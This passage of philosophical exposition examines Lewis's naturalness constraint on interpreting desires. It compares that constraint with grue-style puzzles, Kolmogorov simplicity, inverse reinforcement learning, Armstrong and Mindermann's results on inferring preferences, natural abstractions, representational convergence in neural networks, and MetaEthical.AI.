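These definitions are correct. A green emerald that stays buried until 2100 is bleen and not observed before then, so it satisfies the second half of the definition of "green". The definitions also have exactly the same form as ours, so the scores on the connective-counting measure are reversed:

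| Property | Starting from green and blue | Starting from grue and bleen |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 | 4 |
| Grue | 4 | 0 |

To us, "grue" seems to describe things that differ in colour according to when somebody observes them. To the other speakers, "green" does.

The symmetry extends to goals. Suppose these people call the life of anyone born on a Monday "lorn" if it lasts an even number of weeks and "evel" if it is long. For everyone else, they call a life "lorn" if it is long and "evel" if it lasts an even number of weeks. They would describe Karl's ordinary desire for a long life as wanting a lorn life unless he was born on a Monday, and in that case an evel one. Lewis's example of a perverse desire is simpler in their terms, because it is just the desire for a lorn life.

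People with eyes like ours can see that an emerald is green without knowing the date, but they need to know the date to tell whether it is grue. If we use this difference to choose the starting words, the ranking depends on what human beings can detect.

### Rankings that depend on us

Goodman accepted a ranking that depends on how people have used predicates. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, he says that people project a predicate when they use it to predict unexamined cases from examined ones. People have projected "green" many times and "grue" hardly ever, so "green" is better entrenched, and we should prefer it when the two lead to conflicting predictions. An interpreter could use this record of past projections to choose between contents, or could rank properties by how similar their instances seem to creatures like us. If either ranking worked, the third premise would be false.

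Lewis objects that such rankings are circular when the task is to explain what gives thoughts their content. Goodman's record describes people who looked at emeralds, said "All emeralds are green" and acted accordingly, but everything they have done so far is compatible with their having meant grue by "green". We can count the record as evidence that they projected green only if we have already interpreted them, which is what the ranking was supposed to help us do.

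Williams (2007), in *Eligibility and Inscrutability*, notes that if we have already settled what people think, we can use their judgements of simplicity to settle what their words mean. But Lewis needed the naturalness constraint for thought as well, and using people's judgements to settle what they think would be directly circular.

Schwarz thinks Lewis dismissed these alternatives too quickly. One of his examples is a sentence too long for anyone to use. We could say that it means whatever follows from the grammar that is simplest to state in English. This is not circular, because the statement of the grammar contains no such sentences. He also thinks a subjective notion of naturalness might help explain the content of thoughts, although he does not work out how.

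We could develop the suggestion by describing similarity without mentioning thoughts. Quine began this in his 1969 essay *Natural Kinds*. If we reward an animal for responding to a red circle, it will respond more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle. We can observe this without knowing what the animal believes, so a similarity ranking based on such responses would avoid Lewis's circularity.

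But the ranking would cover too little. Karl's responses can show which colours and tastes he treats alike, but he never responds to the state of strangers he will never meet. To extend the ranking to such cases, we would have to say which unobserved things are similar to the ones he has responded to. Grue-like extensions fit his responses as well as ordinary ones do, so something else would have to rule them out.

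Williams considers ranking properties by the length of their definitions in English, with shorter definitions making a property more eligible. This correctly ranks green above grue, but gives bad results elsewhere. Suppose the French word "vert" covers slightly bluer shades than "green". Since English has a word for green and none for the slightly bluer colour, the theory would favour the conclusion that French speakers are wrong about which things are vert. It would do even worse with creatures in an alien environment whose most important features have no English names. The ranking also depends on what English words refer to, so it cannot be part of an explanation of reference from the ground up.

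Williams thinks we might tolerate an arbitrary ranking if reference explained nothing. That view is possible for words but harder to accept for goals, because Karl's desire for a long life seems to explain why he takes his tablets. If a French-speaking interpreter could truly ascribe a slightly different desire to him, we would have to ask which desire made him take them.

These difficulties give the third premise some support but do not prove it. The theory that uses reasons in place of naturalness also relies on something objective, and it does not rank properties by definition. Goodman's symmetry does show that anyone who ranks properties by definition has to say where the definitions start.

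### What physics can supply

Lewis takes the most natural properties to be those that physicists describe, such as mass and charge. He argues that a physicalist should welcome this view, because physicists claim to discover which properties are the most basic, and someone who thinks all classifications are equal cannot make sense of that part of their work.

However, physicists' predictions alone cannot single out these properties. We could replace "positive charge" and "negative charge" with two grue-like words that swap what they apply to in 2100, and restate every law to match. The new theory would make the same predictions. It would look more complicated to us, but someone who had grown up with the new words would find ours more complicated.

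As Williams explains, Lewis noticed that we can take a whole physical theory and invent a predicate F that applies to things just when the theory is true. The single sentence "Something is F" is then as informative as the theory and far shorter. This is why Lewis judges the simplicity of theories in terms of perfectly natural properties, so the ranking of properties by naturalness has to be in the world already.

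If it is, we still have to connect mass and charge with the things people want. For some chemical properties this is easy. Drobňák gives a simplified definition of a hydrogen atom that Sider uses, which takes two connectives: there is an electron and a proton, and the electron orbits the proton. Defining a human being or fame in the same terms would take far longer, if it is possible at all. Lewis needed only that such definitions exist and are shorter than those of perverse alternatives, but Williams cast doubt even on this.

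### Williams's Pythagorean worlds

An interpretation on which "dog" applies to whatever is paired with a dog usually takes a few more symbols to state than the ordinary one, so naturalness tends to favour the ordinary interpretation. Williams looked for a perverse interpretation that does not start from the ordinary one, and found it in a theorem that the logician Leon Henkin published in 1949. Henkin showed how to construct, for any consistent theory, an interpretation that makes it true. We can build the interpretation from any things we like; we used a teapot and the Moon for the theory about Rex, and Williams uses numbers.

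Suppose a theory contains everything that the members of a community consider too obvious to question, is consistent, and leaves open whether there are infinitely many things. (If our own community's theory does not leave this open, Williams asks us to consider a more cautious community.) Henkin's method then provides an interpretation in which all the community's words are about a finite set of numbers. We can state this interpretation by listing the numbers to which each predicate applies. The list would be enormous, but its length is fixed, whatever physical objects are made of.

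The length of the ordinary interpretation depends on how far down the perfectly natural properties lie. Suppose that quarks are the smallest particles in our world. In another possible world, everything from quarks upwards is the same, but each quark consists of smaller particles, and those are the ones that have perfectly natural properties. Every definition of a dog or a stone then has to go down one more layer, so it gets longer. We can imagine worlds with as many extra layers as we like.

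Suppose, to use invented figures, that the list of numbers takes a billion connectives and the ordinary interpretation takes 400 million in our world. If each extra layer doubles the length of the ordinary interpretation, it takes 800 million connectives in a world with one extra layer and 1.6 billion in a world with two. In the world with two, the interpretation in terms of numbers is simpler. Both interpretations make everything in the community's theory true, so the constraint selects the one in terms of numbers, which is more eligible. The people there walk their dogs and talk about them exactly as we do, but their word "dog" does not refer to dogs. Williams calls such worlds Pythagorean, after the ancient philosophers who were said to believe that everything is number.

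It is very hard to believe that the internal structure of quarks could make this difference. Nobody knows how long either interpretation is in our own world, so for all we know that world is Pythagorean too. Even if it is not, Lewis's theory would leave us with no good reason to think we are talking about dogs.

Williams traces the problem to the assumption that perfectly natural properties exist only at the smallest scale. If being a dog, or some closely related property of living things, were itself perfectly natural, adding layers beneath it would not lengthen the definition of being a dog. He considers this a drastic remedy, since we would have to believe in many more basic properties just to solve a problem about meaning.

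His argument is about words and does not carry over directly to goals. The theory it addresses requires an interpretation to make the speakers' obvious truths come out true, whereas Lewis also requires Karl's desires to make sense of what Karl's body does. Schwarz thinks Lewis's own theory rules out interpretations in terms of numbers long before naturalness becomes relevant.

But a related difficulty remains for goals. Suppose distances and durations are perfectly natural in all the layered worlds. We can then define a goal of moving along certain paths at certain times, with a different timetable for each course of evidence Karl might receive. If we can describe the evidence in equally basic terms, extra layers of particles will lengthen the definition of fame but not the definition of this goal. With enough layers, following the timetable becomes a more natural goal for Karl than fame,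 though nothing in his life has changed. We could reject the timetable because nobody has a reason to want such a thing for its own sake, but naturalness would still count in its favour.

### What could stand behind the ranking

Lewis did not commit himself to one account of what makes properties natural. Armstrong's account uses universals, which many things can literally have in common and which are wholly present in each of them. If there is a universal of unit charge, two electrons share it much as two overlapping carpets share a patch of floor. Armstrong thought there were only as many universals as we need to explain how things resemble one another and what they can cause, and so none for being grue, being owned by Fred, or being either golden or wooden.

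Lewis says a perfectly natural property could be one whose instances are exactly the things that share a single universal. Less natural properties, such as being metallic, could correspond to families of related universals. Universals do not depend on anyone's interests, so the ranking of properties by naturalness would be the same for people, crows and Martians.

Someone who does not believe in universals can say that some classes are natural and others are not, and that nothing further explains this. Lewis treats this as a respectable alternative. He also considers starting with resemblance, but the ordinary idea that one thing resembles another is not enough, and we would need a basic relation that holds when some things, possibly infinitely many, resemble one another and do not resemble certain others in the same way. Either alternative would also give one ranking for all subjects.

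If we are taking naturalness as basic anyway, we could take degrees of naturalness as basic too, and say that being famous is more natural than some perverse alternative without defining either in terms of particles. This would avoid the long definitions. But Williams points out that we have to compare whole interpretations, and comparisons between single properties may not be enough for that. Suppose interpretations A, B and C each ascribe three basic desires to Karl, and their contents compare as follows:

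| Desire | Most natural content | Next | Least natural content |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | B | C |
| Second | B | C | A |
| Third | C | A | B |

Suppose interpretations A, B and C each assign contents to a subject's three desires. A assigns a more natural content than B to two of the three, B does the same against C, and C does the same against A. If we could measure the naturalness of each content by the length of its definition, we could add up the lengths to compare the interpretations. A bare ranking of properties gives us no numbers to add, so it may fail to settle what a subject wants, even though the ranking is the same for every subject.

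In *Writing the Book of the World*, Sider extends the idea beyond properties, arguing that words such as "and", "not" and "there is" can also match the structure of reality better or worse. Anyone who measures naturalness by counting connectives needs something like this. Suppose a language has a single connective that turns three conditions into "the first if the third holds, and otherwise the second". Its speakers can define "grue" by applying the connective to green, blue and observed before 2100, which lowers grue's score from 4 to 1. To rule this out, we have to say that "and", "or" and "not" are better connectives to count, and Sider has an account of why they might be. His ranking would be the same for all subjects, but definitions in its terms would be no shorter, so it does not help with the layers of particles.

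The philosopher of science Richard Boyd looked for naturalness much closer to everyday life. Members of a species share many features, and processes such as interbreeding and common descent keep these features together. No single feature is essential, since a tiger born without stripes is still a tiger. Boyd called such a group of features a homeostatic property cluster. He thought human goodness might be one too, because the things that satisfy people's needs, such as friendship and cooperation, tend to support one another. If so, Karl's wish for friendship could have an eligible content even though nobody could define friendship in terms of quarks.

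But Boyd also held that which clusters count as natural depends partly on what scientists in a given field are trying to explain. A classification that suits an ecologist may not suit an economist. We therefore get several rankings of naturalness, and would need some way to decide which field is relevant to Karl's desires. The cluster of human needs would also be a poor guide to the goals of the creature that lays out shells.

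Jonathan Schaffer has argued that sciences such as biology and geology have their own natural properties, wherever there are laws and real similarities. Every science would then contribute to a single list of natural properties, but Williams asks whether psychology does too. If the list includes belief and desire, we may be assuming part of what Lewis wanted to explain, but without psychology, the definitions of many things people want, including tools and kindness, may still be very long.

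Most of the accounts that give every subject the same ranking therefore start far from ordinary goals, while Boyd's starts close to them but may give different rankings for different purposes. If Lewis's argument works, it shows that some objective ranking exists, but not that any of these accounts provides one that can do what he needs.

### Natural properties and natural kinds

Lewis's naturalness constraint concerns natural properties, which are different from natural kinds. A natural kind is a group of things, such as gold or tigers, whose members share enough of their underlying nature that we can learn a lot about all of them by studying a few. Philosophers sometimes overlook this difference and object that people want many things that do not form natural kinds, such as money and fame.

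Having a mass of exactly one kilogram may be a very natural property, but the things that have it are not a natural kind. A bag of sugar and a small rabbit could both have it, and studying the sugar would teach you almost nothing about the rabbit. Tigers are a natural kind, but being a tiger is far from perfectly natural on Lewis's measure. So the fact that money is not a natural kind does not count against ascribing a desire for money.

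The confusion may come partly from a familiar story about the word "fish". People once called whales fish, and scientists then discovered that they were not. Some philosophers conclude that "fish" had always referred to a natural kind, whatever its users thought. Schwarz doubts the story, but argues that even if it is true, there is a better explanation. Speakers may already have understood "fish" to mean something like "whatever is of the same biological sort as these". That would explain why they accepted the correction, and why nobody expects scientists to discover that some unmarried men are not bachelors.

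A desire can include the same condition or leave it out. A marine biologist who wants to photograph a fish will be disappointed to learn that she has photographed a whale. A child who wants to see a big fish may be delighted with a whale, even after someone explains the difference. If the constraint favoured natural kinds regardless of fit, we would have to conclude that the child had not got what she wanted. On Lewis's theory, her delight is a reason to ascribe to her a desire to see a big sea creature, even though whales and fish together are not a natural kind.

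Drobňák quotes an example of Schwarz's that is harder for Lewis. A community eats only root vegetables and one rare mushroom, and calls both "food". The root vegetables alone form a much more natural category. Someone who thought that naturalness always outweighs other considerations would have to say that the word refers only to root vegetables, and might add that these people do not really want the mushroom. Lewis can reply that hungry people who eat the mushroom are hard to interpret as wanting only roots. He can also look for a property that roots and mushrooms share, such as being nourishing. Nourishing things are not a natural kind, since they include milk and honey as well as turnips, but people can want nourishment without caring what kind of thing provides it.

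## Simplicity as a substitute for naturalness

Lewis compares goals by the length of their definitions, which must start from perfectly natural properties. A computer scientist might hope to compare goals without assuming that any properties are natural, because counting the characters in a program doesn't require a view about universals or quarks.

The usual measure is Kolmogorov complexity, which the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov proposed in 1965. The complexity of an object x is the length of the shortest program that prints a description of it:

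K_L(x) = length in bits of the shortest program in language L that prints x

A string of a million zeros has low complexity, because one line of code can print it. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because any program that prints it has to contain nearly the whole record. Similarly, a desire for a long life should have a shorter program than Lewis's desire about Mondays, which adds a test for the day of birth and another for even numbers. An interpreter might therefore choose the interpretation with the shortest program from all those that fit Karl.

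### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Researchers in machine learning have tested this idea on a simplified kind of agent. The agent is in one of several states, and each action takes it to another state, with chance sometimes affecting which one. A policy assigns an action to every state. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state. In reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function, and the computer searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time.

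Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward from the policy. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem its standard form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to model how people and animals learn and to build machines that behave well in a given domain.

Even if the agent is perfectly rational and the observer knows its whole policy, many rewards fit its behaviour. A reward of zero for everything fits any policy, just as total indifference fitted everything Mary did. Ng and Russell avoided such answers by looking for the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. But the behaviour fits the rejected rewards too, so it cannot show that this rule chooses the correct one.

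Other rewards fit for a less obvious reason, called potential shaping. We assign each state s any number we like, its potential Φ(s), and add the following to the reward for moving from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the factor by which the agent discounts rewards that come one step later. Suppose that Karl does not discount, so γ is 1. He walks from home to the station and takes a train to the seaside, where his day ends. We give the station a potential of 3 and everywhere else 0. Karl now gains 3 whenever he arrives at the station and loses 3 whenever he leaves it. These amounts cancel on every route, so the best route is the same as before. We have now ascribed to Karl a love of arriving at the station and a hatred of leaving it, and none of his journeys could show that we are wrong. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gives the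 general result that shaping never changes which policies are best, provided that the potential is zero wherever a finite episode ends.

Recent theorems establish how much ambiguity remains when an agent chooses better actions more often, rather than always choosing the best. The zero reward no longer fits such an agent if it has clear preferences, because under that reward it would choose at random. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, for a fixed environment and starting point, such an agent's behaviour determines the reward except for potential shaping and changes to cases that never arise. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), more data from the same environment will not remove the ambiguity from shaping, though a reward that depends only on the state can sometimes be identified up to a constant. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning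 with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) uses a convention to pick one reward from each set of equivalent ones.

This ambiguity is much milder than the one Lewis found, but only because the researchers have already done part of the interpreter's work by describing the states and, usually, assuming that the agent knows how its environment works. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel, warns that a learned reward can absorb beliefs and constraints that the model leaves out. If a driver avoids a bridge because she thinks it is closed, and the model doesn't include that belief, the learned reward will make it look as if she dislikes the bridge.

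### Armstrong and Mindermann's planners

An observer who could change Karl's environment could test whether he loves stations, for example by arranging for his day to end at a station. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, accept that a wide enough range of environments can remove this sort of ambiguity, but they describe another sort that remains once we allow that the agent may be irrational.

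People forget things, plan badly and act on false beliefs, so an observer cannot assume that they get what they want. He has to work out both a person's reward function R and their planner p, which is a function that takes a reward function and produces a policy. The planner includes all the person's biases. Together, p and R explain a policy π if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the observer already knows the person's complete policy and environment so that, like Lewis's mighty knower, he has nothing more to learn by watching.

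Without further assumptions, an interpreter can ascribe any reward to an agent, because some planner will turn that reward into the observed policy. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simple explanations does not solve this problem.

Suppose Mary orders soup if the waiter says nothing, and salad if he warns her that the mushrooms are bad. That is her whole policy, with two states and two actions. Here are three of the explanations that Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate:

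| Planner | Reward with no warning | Reward after a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | soup 1, salad 0 | soup 0, salad 1 |
| Indifferent: ignores the reward and follows Mary's policy | soup 0, salad 0 | soup 0, salad 0 |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | soup −1, salad 0 | soup 0, salad −1 |

All three explanations predict that Mary chooses soup without a warning and salad after one, but none includes a desire for a pleasant lunch. On the greedy explanation, she wants only to do exactly what she does. On the indifferent one, she wants nothing and acts from habit. On the anti-greedy one, she wants to do anything except what she does, and always fails.

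These explanations are simple because anyone can make them from a sensible explanation with a few extra instructions. We first run the sensible planner on the sensible reward, which gives Mary's policy. Then we write "reward 1 for whatever this policy does and 0 for anything else", and attach the greedy planner. The other two take similarly short instructions. If c is the length of the longest set of extra instructions, then:

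K(degenerate explanation) ≤ K(any explanation that fits) + c

Suppose, for illustration, that the shortest explanation of a whole person takes a billion bits and the extra instructions take a thousand. The degenerate explanations are then at most one millionth longer than the shortest one.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible explanation of a human is probably longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to say which of the person's choices are mistakes. They mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods such as wine and chocolate. A complete policy includes what each person would pay after thinking of each number. A sensible explanation must also say what the chocolate was worth to them, which the degenerate explanations can leave out. Armstrong and Mindermann call the claim a conjecture, since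 proving it would require an exact definition of "sensible".

The conjecture may well be false for some machines. For example, the shortest way to specify all of a chess program's moves could be to say that it searches for checkmate. The greedy explanation would then have to contain both that description and the extra instructions. The usual way of turning simplicity into probability halves an explanation's probability for each additional bit, so even 20 extra bits would make the greedy explanation about a million times less probable than the sensible one.

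Another of their results does not need the conjecture. Take any sensible explanation, reverse the sign of every reward, and replace the planner p with one that treats each reward as p would treat its opposite:

(−p)(−R) = p(R)

Another explanation of Mary's behavior is that she hates pleasant lunches, but is so bad at avoiding them that she gets one whenever she can. This explanation is longer than the sensible one by little more than two minus signs, one on her goal and one on how she pursues it, so simplicity gives us little reason to reject it. Naturalness gives us no better reason, because an unpleasant lunch is about as natural as a pleasant one.

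The proofs assume a programming language in which the extra instructions are short, and they measure simplicity by length alone. Armstrong and Mindermann consider other measures in an appendix. Counting running time as well seems to penalize the greedy explanation, which has to work out Mary's policy once for every dish on the menu, but not the indifferent one, which works it out only once. Limiting the complexity of just the planner or just the reward does not help either, because each degenerate explanation makes one of the two trivial. Even if we required the planner and the reward to be about equally complex, we could use the indifferent explanation for some states and the greedy one for the rest.

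Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about what rewards people are likely to have and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The observer cannot get these from observation alone. Since people often agree about what others want and where they have gone wrong, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people already share such assumptions. Lewis would have called these assumptions principles of folk psychology.

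### What Lewis holds fixed

In his proof, Lewis assumes that Karl acts rationally on his beliefs and values, and then changes both together. Armstrong and Mindermann leave beliefs out and change Karl's rationality and his reward together. Solving one problem therefore doesn't solve the other. Requiring Karl to maximise expected utility excludes the indifferent planner and the anti-greedy planner, which seeks the lowest reward, but he may still expect and welcome the agony of strangers. If we could settle what he believes, we could rule out that he expects their agony, but we would still have to exclude the anti-greedy planner.

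Armstrong and Mindermann's own example of Alice, a poker player, is closer to Lewis's problem. She holds two kings, and the cards on the table give her a very strong hand, which Bob can beat only if he holds two tens. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want his money and be relying on the odds, which are heavily in her favour. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the tens. Alice is rational on both accounts, but her goals in one are the opposite of her goals in the other.

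If Alice were a computer program, we could look at her code. One version might estimate her chances of winning from the cards and call if they are good, and another might estimate them from Bob's behaviour and call if they are bad. But we could learn what she wants from the code only if a variable with a name like "chance of winning" really stands for her chance of winning. Armstrong and Mindermann admit this, and Lewis's opponents faced the same difficulty with sentences in Mary's desire box.

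Simplicity gives us an objection to some of Lewis's perverse interpretations. A Karl who thinks people suffer only where he is not looking needs a program that treats observed and unobserved people differently, whereas an ordinary Karl can expect strangers to be much like his neighbours. The strength of this objection depends on how good our measure of program length is.

### The choice of language

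A program is short or long only in a particular programming language. We can translate between languages by writing an interpreter, a program in one language that runs programs from the other. If c is the length of that interpreter in language A, then for every object x:

K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c

The constant c is the same for every x, so a constant of a few thousand bits hardly matters for an object whose shortest program is a billion bits long. But it can matter for goals, because people can usually state their goals in a sentence, and a gerrymandered goal may differ from an ordinary one by a single clause. Suppose a long life takes 100 bits in language A and Lewis's Monday goal takes 160. Language B has built-in commands for "lorn" and "evel", the invented words that make the Monday goal simple, so in B the long life takes 160 bits and the Monday goal takes 100. The formula allows this reversal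 whenever the constants for translating in each direction are at least 60 bits, and any real interpreter program would be much longer than that.

The constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that someone could devise a language in which the sensible explanation of a person is just the character 0 and all rival explanations are enormously long. They say that finding a principled way to exclude such languages is a long-standing open problem.

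This is largely Goodman's problem about "green" and "grue" again, except that the choice of language has a limited effect. No language can make every gerrymandered goal short, because there are fewer than 2ⁿ programs shorter than n bits. And if translating between two languages takes at most 1,000 bits in either direction, then whenever two goals differ in length by more than 2,000 bits in one language, the shorter goal is also shorter in the other. The measure can therefore exclude a goal with thousands of unrelated exceptions without depending much on the language, but whether it excludes a goal with a single exception about Mondays does depend on the language.

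An interpreter also has to choose how strings of symbols describe goals, and this choice too can favour lorn lives over long ones. He could avoid both choices by using only languages whose basic words stand for perfectly natural properties, but that would be Lewis's theory with programs in place of definitions. If he instead uses languages that human programmers find convenient, he is relying on what seems simple to us.

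### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth, a researcher in AI safety, has looked for a measure of naturalness in the world itself. His natural abstraction hypothesis starts from the fact that most details of a thing make no difference far away from it. Someone watching from the stands can see a football's position and speed, but the position of each molecule in the ball has no detectable effect on them. Wentworth suggests that a few summaries like position and speed capture nearly everything that matters at a distance, and that many kinds of mind, including ours, will learn roughly the same ones.

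A latent is a variable in an agent's model that explains the agent's observations. Suppose that two agents make the same predictions but explain them with different latents. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove that under certain conditions one agent's latents must be functions of the other's, so that translation is possible. They also show that these are the most general conditions that guarantee it, and that approximate versions suffice.

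An explanatory post, also called *Natural Latents*, illustrates the two conditions with a pair of pictures. Alice draws random green and purple lines, then sends only the green ones to Bob, who adds random purple lines of his own. The green lines are a natural latent because anyone can recover them from either picture alone and, once we know them, we can learn nothing more about one picture from the other. Any model that fully explains what the pictures have in common must therefore contain the information in the green lines.

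This improves on counting symbols, because whether one thing gives us information about another depends on probabilities, which stay the same if we rename the colours. So people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would find the same latent in the pictures.

But the theorem assumes that both agents make the same predictions about the same observations, and Karl's predictions are part of what we are trying to find out when we interpret him. The theorem also constrains only which variables a mind is likely to use, not which combinations of their values it might want. For example, the length of Karl's life and the day of his birth may both be natural latents, and Lewis's Monday desire is a function of the two.

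*An Ontology of Representations* objects that the pressures on what a system learns depend on its scale and on the observer. A creature the size of a bacterium might have little use for the position of a football. On this view, current AI systems mostly learn the statistics of a world that people have photographed and described at a human scale. The objection doesn't affect the theorem, which takes the observations as given, but it counts against the hope that one set of abstractions is right for every mind.

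### Do different networks find the same similarities?

If machines with different designs learned to treat the same things as similar, that would be some evidence that the similarities do not depend on any one observer. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) argues that neural networks are converging in this way on a shared statistical model of reality.

A network turns each picture or sentence into a list of numbers, which we can treat as a position in a space. Items the network treats as similar are close together. To compare two networks, Huh and colleagues found each item's ten nearest neighbours in both networks and counted how many were the same. Among 78 vision models, those that succeeded at more tasks were more alike. They also compared vision models with language models, giving the vision models pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions.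 Better language models were more similar to the vision models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1, which means that on average fewer than two of the ten neighbours were the same. Huh and colleagues left open whether that counts as strong similarity.

They suggest several causes. Fewer representations will work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend to settle on simple solutions. They also prove that convergence would occur in an idealised world, where certain networks learn to measure the similarity of two observations by how much more often they occur together than chance would predict:

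similarity(a, b) = log( P(a, given that b is nearby) / P(a) )

A network that sees pictures and a network that reads captions will arrive at the same numbers if every event has exactly one picture and exactly one caption, but real pictures and captions don't meet this condition. Huh and colleagues ask how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", or how a sentence could convey the experience of a total eclipse.

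Later tests have narrowed the claim. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that large networks can score as similar merely because they are large. Wider networks produce more similarity by chance, and deeper ones have more layers from which to pick the best match. To correct for this, they shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and measured how much similarity remained. They then measured how closely language models' similarity to vision models tracked the language models' ability. After the correction, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA, a common measure of overall geometry, but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours. They concluded that networks are converging on which things they place close together, but not on how far apart they place them.

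Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, suspected that models agreed even on nearest neighbours only because there were so few items to choose from. The original test used 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions. With 15 million, the score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Two vision models, or two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. A vision model might match a photograph of a car with another car in the same pose, while a language model matched its caption with a description of the same make. Agreement held steady when the researchers compared the nearest one per cent of items instead of the nearest ten items. The networks seem to share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

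Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that these studies differ partly because some of their tests are stricter than others. Ten neighbours out of 15 million are much closer than ten out of 1,024, so at least part of the fall comes from testing for finer agreement. They also question Gröger and colleagues' correction. For one family of language models, the correction turned a correlation of 0.68 into −0.85, but when Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead of the best-matching ones, the trend kept its direction. They therefore consider it an open question whether overall geometry converges.

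The fine distinctions matter most to an interpreter. Two networks may both separate long lives from short ones but differ in whether they also separate lives that began on a Monday from the rest. Agreement on broad categories would help him reject a goal that groups teapots with planets, but not one that differs from an ordinary goal by a small exception.

The networks may also agree because they share a design. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models with random settings scored 0.864 on CKA, a measure of similarity, while trained ones scored 0.612. Shared design must therefore account for some of the similarity, though Gröger and colleagues found that network size can inflate CKA scores. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), three of four models grouped words on related topics, but only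 one reliably grouped synonyms that looked different. This suggests that the models had learned which words people use together more than what the words mean.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for some convergence overwhelming, but finds no consensus on what the networks converge towards. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks align but rejects the Platonic explanation. Huh and colleagues describe the endpoint in terms of a probability distribution over events. Such a distribution is not a representation, so it is unclear how representations could converge to it.

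Even perfect convergence would leave open what the networks represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the disjunction problem. If a state occurs in response to horses, and also to cows on dark nights, it might represent horses and sometimes be wrong, or represent horses-or-cows-in-the-dark and always be right. Finding the same state in a second network wouldn't tell us which. Similarly, every emerald in the networks' training data is both green and grue, so their agreement about those emeralds doesn't show which property they both represent.

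Stronger evidence of objectivity would come from systems that shared neither our data nor our designs, such as machines built by Martians to explore Mars. If these also treated the same things as alike, it would be hard to attribute the agreement to human habits. An interpreter could then use the shared similarities to rank contents without relying on his own tastes, at least for things like those the machines had encountered. He still could not infer that the machines had the same goals, since two chess players can understand a position in the same way and want opposite sides to win.

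### MetaEthical.AI

June Ku, a philosopher and programmer, has tried to write a complete method of interpretation as a computer program, MetaEthical.AI. The program is meant to give an AI system an ethical goal by working out what people value and what they would value if they reasoned better. Ku's method resembles Lewis's, though in a discussion of *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong* Ku names Chalmers and Dennett as sources. Like Lewis, Ku ignores practical limits, and *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and the human brains in it.

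The program first looks for the decision algorithm that a brain carries out. According to *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, brain states must translate into states of the algorithm so that the result is the same whether we let the brain run and then translate, or translate first and then run the algorithm. The best algorithm also compresses the brain's behaviour well, has coherent probabilities, chooses suitable means to its ends, and explains as much of the brain as possible. The program then assigns contents to the algorithm's states. The simplest refer to the subject's own sensations, and others refer to outside things by logical and causal description, for example as the cause of certain sensations.

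These conditions partly answer Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. The algorithm has to match the brain's inner workings as well as its policy, and Ku requires it to pursue its goals sensibly, which counts against a planner that seeks the lowest reward. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, Ku has added normative assumptions, and Lewis would see the principle of charity in them.

But how well a goal compresses still depends on the language used to describe it. Ku measures compression by Kolmogorov complexity and says this is the only part of the program known to be uncomputable, though a finite approximation could replace it. Ku also assumes a list of the basic things and events in the world, perhaps taken from the AI's own model. If that list contained lorn lives instead of long ones, the program could score the Monday goal as simpler, however much computing power it had.

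A commenter on the talk asked for whom one account of a brain is a better explanation than another. A being with perfect knowledge of physics could predict everything Mary did without mentioning soup or desires, so it would not need the program's output. The commenter would want such a being to interpret people by their own standards of what counts as a belief or a desire. In reply to an earlier version of this worry, Ku said that physical states really are beliefs and desires if they play the right role. Lewis would agree, but he would add that there is a fact about which role is right only if some properties are more natural than others.

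## Applying the constraints to trained AI systems

Ku's program needs a complete causal model of a brain, which nobody has. Engineers come much closer to having one for an artificial neural network. A network contains a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. When a picture or a question goes in, the computer combines it with the weights to calculate further numbers, called activations, and finally an output. Unlike someone studying Karl's brain, an engineer can read every weight and activation, run the same input twice, or change a single number and see how the output changes.

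### Lewis's problem with a network in place of Karl

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) revives radical interpretation as a research programme for AI and distinguishes three versions by the evidence they allow. Davidson's version starts from behavioural evidence, Lewis's from physical evidence, and the computational version from a system's algorithm and the states it goes through. For a network, the evidence in the computational version includes its weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, as well as relevant facts about its surroundings.

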